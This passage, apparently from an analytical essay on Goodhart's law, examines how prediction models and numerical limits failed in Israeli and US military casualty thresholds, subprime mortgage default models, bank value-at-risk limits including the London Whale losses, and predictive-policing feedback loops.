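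General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, later said that the value for a low-level enemy commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. +972 Magazine cites his account of needing special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths. So a strike above the cut-off was still possible, but someone more senior had to approve it.

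Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018, a change that attracted little attention. A low cut-off can't protect people whom planners fail to count, and the number of civilians killed in the strikes is disputed. In March 2022 the American-led coalition acknowledged at least 1,437 civilian deaths since 2014, which Responsible Statecraft (2022) describes as far below outside estimates. In ten cases that the coalition had just accepted as credible, it counted 18 dead, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated between 45 and 166 for the same incidents.

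### Israel's limits and the estimates behind them

The Israeli military had four levels of permitted risk, which Kingsley describes as zero, up to 5, up to 10 and up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. In previous wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the army made 20 the standard, even for strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, and let mid-ranking officers approve such strikes themselves. Two of +972 Magazine's sources recalled limits of 15 or 20 for strikes on junior militants. To target a few senior commanders, the army knowingly approved strikes that endangered more than 100 people.

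A limit on each strike doesn't limit total deaths. On 8 October the army also ordered that its strikes in Gaza could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day, enough for 25 strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20. It dropped this cap two days later. If officers had accepted 15 civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list, they could have killed 555,000 civilians, almost a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit on any strike. Nothing like this happened, but the list was too long for the limit on each strike to have prevented it.

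The limit also applied to an estimate, and the estimate was often crude. In the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's other residents. When they lacked the time, they used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with its level before the war. They assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as the neighbourhood. In simplified form,

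$$\text{people inside} \approx \text{prewar residents} \times \frac{\text{current phone use in the sector}}{\text{prewar phone use in the sector}}.$$

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike near Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The neighbourhood was mostly empty. If phone use had fallen to 10% of its pre-war level (an invented figure), the formula would have estimated 1.6 people in the house, well below every limit except zero. But dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers told the reporters that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. The military said it had been trying to destroy a tunnel.

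The war had broken the link between phone activity and the number of people present, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call a causal failure. Families who stayed behind crowded together, and power cuts and network failures made inhabited areas look empty. The limit allowed strikes on crowded houses that looked empty but blocked strikes on empty houses that looked crowded, so underestimates were more common among the approved strikes than among all the strikes officers considered.

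Starting in November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis about the model, according to two US military officials. Counting the dead after each strike would have shown how far off the model's estimates were, but 11 officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to do this. The IDF says it uses a variety of methods to make its estimates as accurate as possible. It did not address questions about this model in its reply to the New York Times.

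### Did the ceiling become a permission?

A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths is a ceiling if officers weigh every strike on its merits and use the limit only to rule out the worst ones, but it becomes a permission if any estimate below 20 is enough for approval. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. described it as a permission. He said the army told officers directly that they could kill any Hamas soldier "along with many civilians", and that in practice nobody applied the principle of proportionality. The IDF replied that commanders assess the expected harm and military advantage for each target and do not approve strikes by category.

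The pattern of deaths is consistent with A.'s account. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. These figures can't confirm the account, because the army was also carrying out far more strikes than usual, and some of the deadliest may have been expected to kill few civilians.

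Officers also seem to have taken the limit seriously. B. recalled that after the first week it fell from 15 to 5, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army later raised it again. From 5 November, officers needed special approval for any strike that put more than 10 civilians at risk if the target was a junior militant who was no immediate danger to Israeli troops. The army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. Some of that fall came from efforts to save ammunition, but B.'s complaint suggests that a low limit did prevent strikes.

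Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the cap of 500 civilians a day as a quota they had to reach. His warning isn't evidence that they did. Military officials said the cap was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes.

The army's records could show which description is right. If officers stopped weighing strikes once the estimate was under the limit, they would have approved strikes on junior militants about as often when 18 civilian deaths were expected as when three were, and the approval rate would have dropped sharply above 20. If they weighed each case, the approval rate would have fallen gradually as expected deaths rose. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the estimates are secret.

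### The legal debate

The law of war has no numerical threshold for either prediction. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take all feasible precautions, and to refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Kingsley notes that the law is vague about what counts as feasible or excessive.

Most of the criticism of Israel's limits concerns their use for a whole class of people. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes and definitely wouldn't be in others, so no army can fix a tolerable number for a category of targets. The IDF accepts that each strike needs its own assessment and denies having skipped it. It adds that a strike's legality depends on what the commander knew beforehand, not on the result. That standard is fair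 to a commander who makes a reasonable mistake, but it also means that an army with poor information about who is in a house may have fewer expected deaths to weigh. The duty to take precautions is supposed to prevent this, but lawyers can disagree about whether an hour of checking per building is feasible for an army that drops hundreds of bombs a day.

Lavender raises a similar problem about distinction. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which Israel has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt triggers this rule. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which puts Israeli forces at risk of breaking the rules on distinction. The IDF replies that its analysts, not its tools, decide who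 is a target. This answers the criticism only if the analysts examine the evidence against each person, and 20 seconds is too short to do that.

### What the death toll can reveal

The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites a United Nations count of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed since 7 October 2023, more than 18,000 of them children. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israeli military data up to May 2025, 83% of the people Israeli forces had killed in Gaza were civilians. These figures cover all kinds of attack, including ground fighting, so they can't isolate Lavender's effect. The 83% figure would also be too high if the data left out fighters the army killed but did not identify.

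A high civilian share doesn't necessarily mean that Lavender marked the wrong people. Suppose that each strike kills the marked man and c other people, all civilians, and that a share e of the marked men are not militants. The civilian share of the dead is then

$$\frac{c+e}{c+1}.$$

If each strike kills five other people and there is no misidentification, civilians make up 83% of the deaths. An error rate of 10% raises that share only to 85%. If each strike kills one other person, the share is 50% without misidentification and 55% with the same error rate. In this model, the number of civilian deaths that officers accept for each target matters much more than the accuracy of the ratings, and most of the civilian deaths would still have occurred if Lavender had made no errors.

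This also helps explain a dispute about whether AI made the bombing more or less deadly. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. A critic in the same report replied that faster targeting, combined with a higher tolerance for civilian deaths, leads to a higher toll. Both could be right, because if better information halves the civilian deaths per strike and faster targeting triples the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

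Speed is also a selling point in the United States. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for recommending targets, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the operator has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. A commander would also need to know how many of the 80 were correct.

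RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, judges that the Israeli military's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. Those outsiders would need to see the threshold in force on each day, the ratings of the people the army bombed, and what it later learned about who they were, though it may never have identified many of the dead.

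## Lending and banking: default scores and limits on probable losses

Lenders eventually find out whether most of their predictions were right, because a borrower either keeps paying or stops. They also have millions of past loans to learn from. Even so, statistical models of mortgage default failed badly in the United States before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks also use probabilities to set limits on trading losses, and those limits have failed in other ways.

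### Mortgage models fitted before the resale boom

A default model uses recorded facts about a borrower and a loan to estimate the probability that the borrower will stop paying. For American mortgages, one of the main inputs is the FICO score, a summary of a person's credit history. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The score leaves out income and assets. Another input is the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the home's price. Rating agencies used such models to judge securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit problems.

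Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, tested how such a model performs when lenders start selling more of their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 267,500 loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold roughly 35% of subprime loans on average. They then used the model unchanged to predict how many of the loans issued in each later year would default within about two years.

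| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The model predicted fewer defaults for 2004 than for 2001, partly because new borrowers' average FICO score, the recorded measure of their credit history, had risen from 611 to 639.

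The same method had worked while securitisation was still uncommon. A model fitted to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 predicted the default rate of similar loans from 1999 to within a percentage point of the actual 11%, and its error for 2000 was about as small.

Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, account for much of the error at the end of the period but not for the earlier errors. The model missed more than half of the defaults on loans made in 2004, even though national prices were still rising over the next two years. For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year with newer data. They also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The average error for 2006 fell from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1 with newer data, and to 6.1 when house prices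 were added.

Rajan and colleagues emphasise that about half the refitted model's error remains after correcting for house prices. This remaining error, 6.1 points, is only about a quarter of the original error for 2006 and less than a fifth of that year's defaults. But it may understate the effect of securitisation, because the refitted model was fitted to data that included several years in which lenders sold most of their loans.

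### Why lenders stopped asking questions

A lender can learn things about an applicant that aren't reflected in any score. A loan officer who interviews the applicant may find that the applicant's job is insecure, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information because an outsider can't verify it, unlike hard information such as a credit score.

Soft information takes time and money to collect, and it benefits mainly whoever bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose an interview costs $400, one applicant in five with a certain score is a bad risk, and each bad loan costs its owner $10,000 on average. If the lender keeps every loan, an interview saves it $2,000 per applicant on average. If it sells a share α of its loans at a price that depends only on hard information, the saving falls to (1 − α) × $2,000, which is less than the cost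 of the interview once α exceeds 80%. A lender that also earns a fee on every loan it sells would stop interviewing at a lower α.

When the interviews stop, the score means something different. If good risks default 5% of the time and bad risks 40%, a lender that screens out the bad risks has a default rate of 5% at this score. Without screening, the rate is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 12\%.$$

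A model fitted to the screened loans will go on predicting 5%. The borrowers haven't changed, and nobody has falsified anything. Like the Bank of England's equations for M3, the default models left out something that had hardly varied in the past, in this case how careful lenders were.

Several patterns in the data fit this explanation. In 1997 the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates between loans, which suggests that lenders were also using other information to set rates. By 2006 the two measures explained 50%. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where a lender would have learned most from an interview. Rajan and colleagues argue that rates should have spread out if lenders had simply become willing to take on riskier people at each score.

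Documentation also made a difference. A lender has less left to discover when a borrower's income and assets are fully documented. For loans issued in 2006, the yearly refitted models underestimated the default rate by 9.8 percentage points when documentation was full and by 20.1 points when it was thin. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal areas, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the difference. According to the 2015 version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, lenders have an incentive not only to neglect gathering unreported information, but also to make loans that look good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones suggest a worse borrower.

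Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how much each lender sold, so they compare years, but many things besides securitisation changed between 1997 and 2006. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation, so securitisation can't be the only cause of such failures.

In their theory, investors understand what lenders are doing and pay less for the loans. Real investors and rating agencies seem to have been slower. Standard & Poor's raised its model's default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007. For pools of loans from 2005 and 2006, the cushion that protected holders of the safest securities had little relation to the size of the default model's later errors.

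Collecting a longer history would not have helped, because it would only have added loans from the years when lenders still screened. Once enough new loans have defaulted, a model can again predict the average default rate correctly, which is 12% in the example above. But it still can't separate the good risks from the bad ones, because nobody gathered the information that distinguishes them.

### The line at 620

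*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) looks for more direct evidence by comparing borrowers with almost identical credit scores. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, cautioned against lending to people with a FICO score below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same cutoff, which made a loan to someone at 621 easier to sell than one to someone at 619. Since the two borrowers are about equally risky, any difference in how their loans perform should reflect how carefully lenders checked them.

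The data covered more than a million securitised home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, more than twice as many had scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were also more likely to default within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average of 5%, although a higher score should mean a slightly lower risk.

For fully documented loans the cutoff was a score of 600, and twice as many securitised loans lay just above it as just below. Default rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the theory, because a lender with complete documents has less to gain from further checks.

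Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked applicants who scored above 620 less carefully, but give a different reason. In their account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to scrutinise applicants below 620 more closely, and underwriting software spread the practice through the industry. Lenders would then have followed the rule whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

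The two explanations lead to different predictions about loans that lenders kept. Suppose lenders made 250 loans just below the line and sold 200, and made 500 just above it and sold 400. The number of loans sold doubles at the line, but the share sold is 80% on both sides, so ease of sale can't explain why lenders were less careful above it. A dataset of only the sold loans would show the doubling but not the constant share. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at both 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not.

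Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation with a natural experiment. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that made loans harder to sell, and later repealed them. The differences at 620 shrank while the laws were in strict force and returned soon afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, for example by requiring lenders in some cases to have good reason to believe the borrower could pay. They also find that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

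The dispute then turned to which loans belong in the comparison. Keys and his co-authors later argued that only private investors used the line, so adding loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid the jump in the share sold. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Defaults also jumped among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, again with no jump in the share sold. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data that included loans held by banks and still found that securitisation affected screening, but only for subprime loans with little documentation.

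Bubb and Kaufman have the better case about the 620 cutoff, because the original design depends on a jump in the probability of sale there and they find none in their data. Their result doesn't refute the argument about the default models, which rests on changes over time and differences between kinds of loan. It does show that buyers could control how lenders worked when they tried. Under both explanations, a rule that relaxed the checks above 620 made the score a misleading guide to risk around that cutoff.

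### Borrowers who alter their data

Borrowers can also inflate their own scores, a kind of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial. This apparently wasn't why the subprime models failed. If people had inflated their scores to get a mortgage, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards, most often among people with low scores. Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among people with high scores.

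Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, work out what a lender should do if borrowers do alter their data. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data from the past and publishes it. Future applicants can then raise a reported figure x by an amount a, at a cost. In the simplest case the formula adds β points for each unit of x, and altering x by a costs ca²/2, so that small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. An applicant chooses a to maximise

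$$\beta a - \tfrac{1}{2}ca^2,$$

which gives a = β/c. The prediction rises by β²/c, and the applicant spends β²/(2c).

With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone raises x by 0.5, which gains them one point and takes effort worth half a point. People alter a figure more when the formula gives it more weight. Statisticians commonly use techniques that keep a formula's weights small to avoid fitting noise, and Hennessy and Goodhart note that these techniques therefore also reduce this bias.

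The statistician can easily correct the bias in this example by subtracting one point from every prediction, since every applicant gains exactly one point. The weight on x doesn't have to change. If the cost depends on the percentage change in x instead, people with a larger x alter it by more, and the statistician has to lower the weight. With the same values of β and c, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.46. Applicants then inflate x by about 37%, and 1.46 times the inflated value equals twice the true value.

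For more complicated cases, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general method. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how the people in the old data would have altered their figures if they had faced that formula, then measures how well it predicts from the altered figures. The statistician then chooses the formula that predicts best.

Correcting the prediction does not stop applicants from wasting effort. In the first example, everyone spends half a point's worth of effort and nobody gains. An applicant who stayed honest would get a score one point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy gives the data more weight than a planner who also counted this wasted effort would.

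The correction also requires the statistician to know the cost of manipulation, and it works perfectly only if that cost is the same for everyone. Suppose half the applicants have c = 4 and gain one point, while the other half have c = 2 and gain two. Subtracting the average gain of 1.5 makes the predictions right on average, but leaves the first group half a point too low and the second group half a point too high. The lender would then favour applicants with lower manipulation costs.

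In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy apply Goodhart's law to predicted default probabilities that set the interest rate. In their model, borrowers who look weaker have more reason to manipulate their data. For example, suppose a lender recovers 40% of a defaulted loan and needs only to break even. Raising the predicted chance of repayment from 60% to 65% cuts the interest rate by 7.7 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 95% cuts the rate by 3.5 points.

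They also conclude that if borrowers can only report a figure accurately or inflate it by one fixed amount, the lender does worst when some inflate it and others don't, because the lender can't tell them apart. When the figure predicts default strongly, it can be best to give it even more weight than the old data justify, so that everyone inflates it. Subtracting the fixed amount from every borrower's figure then restores the full accuracy of the predictions. When the figure predicts default only weakly, it can be better to reduce its weight and discourage manipulation.

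These corrections help because the true figures still exist and the statistician can infer them. They would not have fixed the mortgage models, which depended on checks that lenders no longer made.

### Value at risk

Banks also use probabilities to limit how much their traders can lose. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with only a stated probability over a stated period. At a level of 99%, it is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x is at most 1%:

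$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = \min\{x : P(\text{loss} > x) \le 1\%\}.$$

A bank can give each trading desk a limit on this figure, and since the 1990s regulators have used it to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. The measure ignores how large the losses beyond the cut-off are. Two invented portfolios show what can go wrong:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | $1 billion | $10 million |
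| Probability of that loss | 0.9% | 2% |
| Value at risk at 99% | $0 | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $9 million | $0.2 million |

A's value at risk is zero because its chance of any loss is below 1%, while B's equals its whole loss because its chance is above 1%. A limit of $5 million would therefore allow A and forbid B, although A's expected loss is 45 times as large.

Every probability in the table is correct, so better forecasting would not help. A regulator who counted how often losses exceeded the stated value of zero would pass A, because A loses money in only 0.9% of periods.

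A trader with such a limit has a reason to look for portfolios like A. If someone pays the trader $8 million per period to take on A's risk, the bank loses $1 million per period on average. But the bank makes a profit in 991 periods out of 1,000, and the trader uses none of the limit.

The measure can also discourage spreading risks. A portfolio like A has a value at risk of zero on its own. If a bank holds two independent portfolios like A, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 1.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is $1 billion.

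### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The losses came from the London traders of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Their positions were so large that other traders called one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank's own task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March.

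According to the Senate inquiry, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for several days in January 2012. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, which cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without any need to sell. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

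Analysts at the bank had argued that the old model overstated the risk. The new one ran on spreadsheets that an employee filled in by copying and pasting. The task force found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the volatility the model calculated. The task force also found signs that the bank's reviewers had hurried their approval under pressure from the office. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

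The new model does not fully explain the losses. The portfolio lost about $400 million on 10 April alone, far more than even the old model's figure. The bank's measure covered a single day at a 95% confidence level, so it could not show how large the worst days might be or how losses might accumulate over months. The Senate inquiry also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and found that managers mostly ignored them or raised the limits. The change of model removed only one of many warnings, and the traders might well have continued under the old model, since the bank had first responded to the January breach by raising the limit.

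### Danielsson's corollary

The economist Jon Danielsson had already applied Goodhart's law to such models in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002). His corollary is that a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes, partly because banks can rearrange their risks to suit the measure. He describes how a bank can use options to lower its value at risk while increasing its worst losses, much as a trader does by choosing portfolio A.

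Another reason is that the models are fitted to data from markets in which banks acted for different reasons, while a common rule makes them act alike. Suppose that many banks have a limit of $100 million and that a fall in prices raises each bank's value at risk to $120 million. Each must sell a sixth of its holdings to get back to the limit. If these sales make prices 10% more volatile, the value at risk rises again to $110 million, and the banks must sell more. The banks are jointly causing volatility that each bank's model treats as independent of their actions, so Perdomo and colleagues would call the prediction performative.

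The London losses are a simpler case because the bank's change to the model was enough to stop the limit from working, regardless of what the rest of the market did. The corollary, like Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, is too strong as a universal statement. A model can remain accurate on most days while regulators use it. The danger is that it will fail on the rare days when many banks have to sell at once, which matter most to a regulator.

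### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, so it does count what happens beyond the cut-off. At 97.5% it averages over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For portfolio A, these consist of the 0.9% in which it loses $1 billion and another 1.6% in which it loses nothing:

$$\frac{0.9\% \times \$1\text{ billion} + 1.6\% \times \$0}{2.5\%} = \$360\text{ million}.$$

The same calculation for B gives $8 million, so the new measure ranks the two portfolios correctly. It also never penalises a bank for combining two portfolios, because the expected shortfall of the pair can't exceed the sum of their separate expected shortfalls.

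The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national regulators to adopt, decided in 2016 to replace value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. If losses follow a normal curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters when large losses are more common than that curve implies.

Expected shortfall also has weaknesses. Because it is an average, it can't distinguish portfolio A from one with a 0.09% chance of losing $10 billion. Both have an expected shortfall of $360 million, but the $10 billion loss might destroy the bank. Expected shortfall also depends on the size of rare losses, which is difficult to estimate. Portfolio A has a 40% chance of going 100 periods without a loss, and someone who relied on that record alone would estimate its expected shortfall as zero.

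Expected shortfall is also harder to check afterwards than value at risk. A regulator can check value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, but checking expected shortfall requires judging whether losses on the few very bad days were as large as predicted. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule can reliably reward honest forecasts of expected shortfall alone, although later work found rules that score it together with value at risk. The Basel standard still tests banks' models by counting the days on which losses exceed value at risk.

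Expected shortfall does not protect against a bad model either. A spreadsheet error that halves the calculated volatility, as the one at JPMorgan probably did, would roughly halve expected shortfall as well. Banks would have the same reason to prefer whichever model gives the lower figure.

Regulators have been slow to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. Canada and Japan began applying the new market-risk rules in 2024. The European Union has postponed its version to January 2027. Britain also chose January 2027 for most of its rules, but in July 2025 its regulator proposed waiting until January 2028 for the part that lets banks use their own models, which relies on expected shortfall. American regulators proposed the change in July 2023, but banks strongly opposed it. They had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025, so the largest American banks entered 2026 with trading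 capital requirements that still depended on value at risk.

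## Policing: forecasts of crime that shape the crime record

A police force's records include only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed, whereas a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. Forces that forecast crime with software train it on these incomplete records. The forecasts then influence where officers go, and so which crimes they notice next.

### What a crime forecast learns from

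Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find themselves. Victims of car theft usually have to report it before an insurer will pay, while drug possession rarely has a victim who would call the police, so officers have to discover it. The number of discovered incidents depends directly on where officers are. The number of reported incidents depends on this less, though people who distrust the police may not call them.

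PredPol, for years the best-known American program for predicting where crimes will happen, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, on the theory that a crime, like an earthquake, tends to have aftershocks nearby. It divides a city into small squares and predicts the rate of crime in square n at time t as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

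Here μ is the square's usual rate, estimated from its past records. Each earlier incident, at time t_i, adds an amount that fades with time, where θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off and ω is how fast the effect fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would at first raise the predicted rate in its square by 0.03 crimes a day, and half of that increase would be gone after about a week.

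The formula uses no information about individuals, which the company's founders gave as a reason to trust it. But a recorded incident raises the forecast by the same amount whether a neighbour reported it or an officer found it because the software had sent him there.

### One extra incident

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. By chance, the police have recorded 11 incidents in North and 10 in South. Each week the force sends its only patrol to the district with the higher count, where it finds and records five incidents. Nobody reports anything in the other district.

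| Weeks of patrols | Incidents recorded in North | Incidents recorded in South | North's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 2 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 3 | 26 | 10 | 72% |
| 10 | 61 | 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 511 | 10 | 98% |

The patrol never visits South. If South had started with the extra incident, the table would be the other way round.

The police could check the forecast every week and find nothing wrong with it, because the next recorded crimes are always in North, as predicted. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data its own use produces. Only information that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as a survey of victims or a patrol sent to South at random, could show that the districts are alike.

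### The urn model and its correction

Few police forces would send every patrol to one district because of a single incident. Ensign and colleagues study a milder rule that chooses an officer's district at random, with odds that depend on the crime record. They model the record as an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that ball's district. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

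When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols that North receives is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting counts. The share does not converge to an even split, however long the software runs. If North starts with 11 balls and the other district with 10, North's share averages 52%, but about one time in three it settles below 42% or above 63%. If each starts with one ball, every split is equally likely.

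When the crime rates differ, even slightly, patrols drift toward the district with more crime. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in a second. If patrols are evenly split, 52% of new records come from the second district. Once it gets 52% of the patrols, it supplies 55% of new records, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that all the patrols eventually go there.

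They count this as a failure because they want each district to get police in proportion to its crime, here 52% and 48%. A police chief who only wanted to find as many crimes as possible might be satisfied, since the rule eventually sends officers to the district with more crime. The case where both districts have equal crime is stronger evidence against the rule, because nothing there justifies unequal patrols.

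They propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit a district. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in North and 100 in South, and has a 10% chance of finding a crime each day in either place. The officer will record about 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. Discarding 90% of North's records and 10% of South's leaves nine in each, which correctly shows that the districts are equal. However, only 18 of the 100 records remain, so the estimate is noisier.

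Reports from residents also weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues compare two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day. Based on those rates, the first area should get 61% of the patrols. If the software learns only from incidents that police discover, the first area ends up with all the patrols. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, their formula gives it 66%. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might not work if reporting rates differ.

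The correction also helped when they simulated PredPol's own algorithm. With it, the forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio instead of varying wildly between simulated years.

### Oakland's drug records

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac (2016), who asked in *To predict and serve?* what would happen if a city used PredPol's published algorithm to look for drug crime. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

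Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas then widened over the year. They conclude that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

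No police force was using the software this way. PredPol told a reporter, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair reply about the product, but it implies that the loop would be a danger with such data. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, answers that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction matters little for drug offences, since officers themselves start most of those reports, though it would matter a great deal for burglary.

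The health survey is also an imperfect standard because it measures drug use, while the police record may include selling, which could be more concentrated in a few places. This might explain some of the difference between the maps, but it could hardly explain a factor of 200.

### The Los Angeles trials

A patrol can also prevent crimes, which lowers the recorded count. If a week of patrols uncovers one incident but deters three burglaries that residents would have reported, the district's count falls by two and the next forecast sends officers elsewhere. Patrols and forecasts keep reinforcing each other only when patrols add more crimes to the record than they keep out of it. That is likely for drug possession and less likely for burglary, so the Oakland simulation doesn't show what happens when software predicts burglaries.

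Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested software that predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately drew a map for every shift, with 20 boxes that were each 150 metres across. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

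In a comparison that also included a trial in Kent, England, Mohler and colleagues found that the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. They scored each map on days when officers weren't using it, so the patrols it directed couldn't affect its score. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% on days with the software's map and 3.5% on days with the analysts' map.

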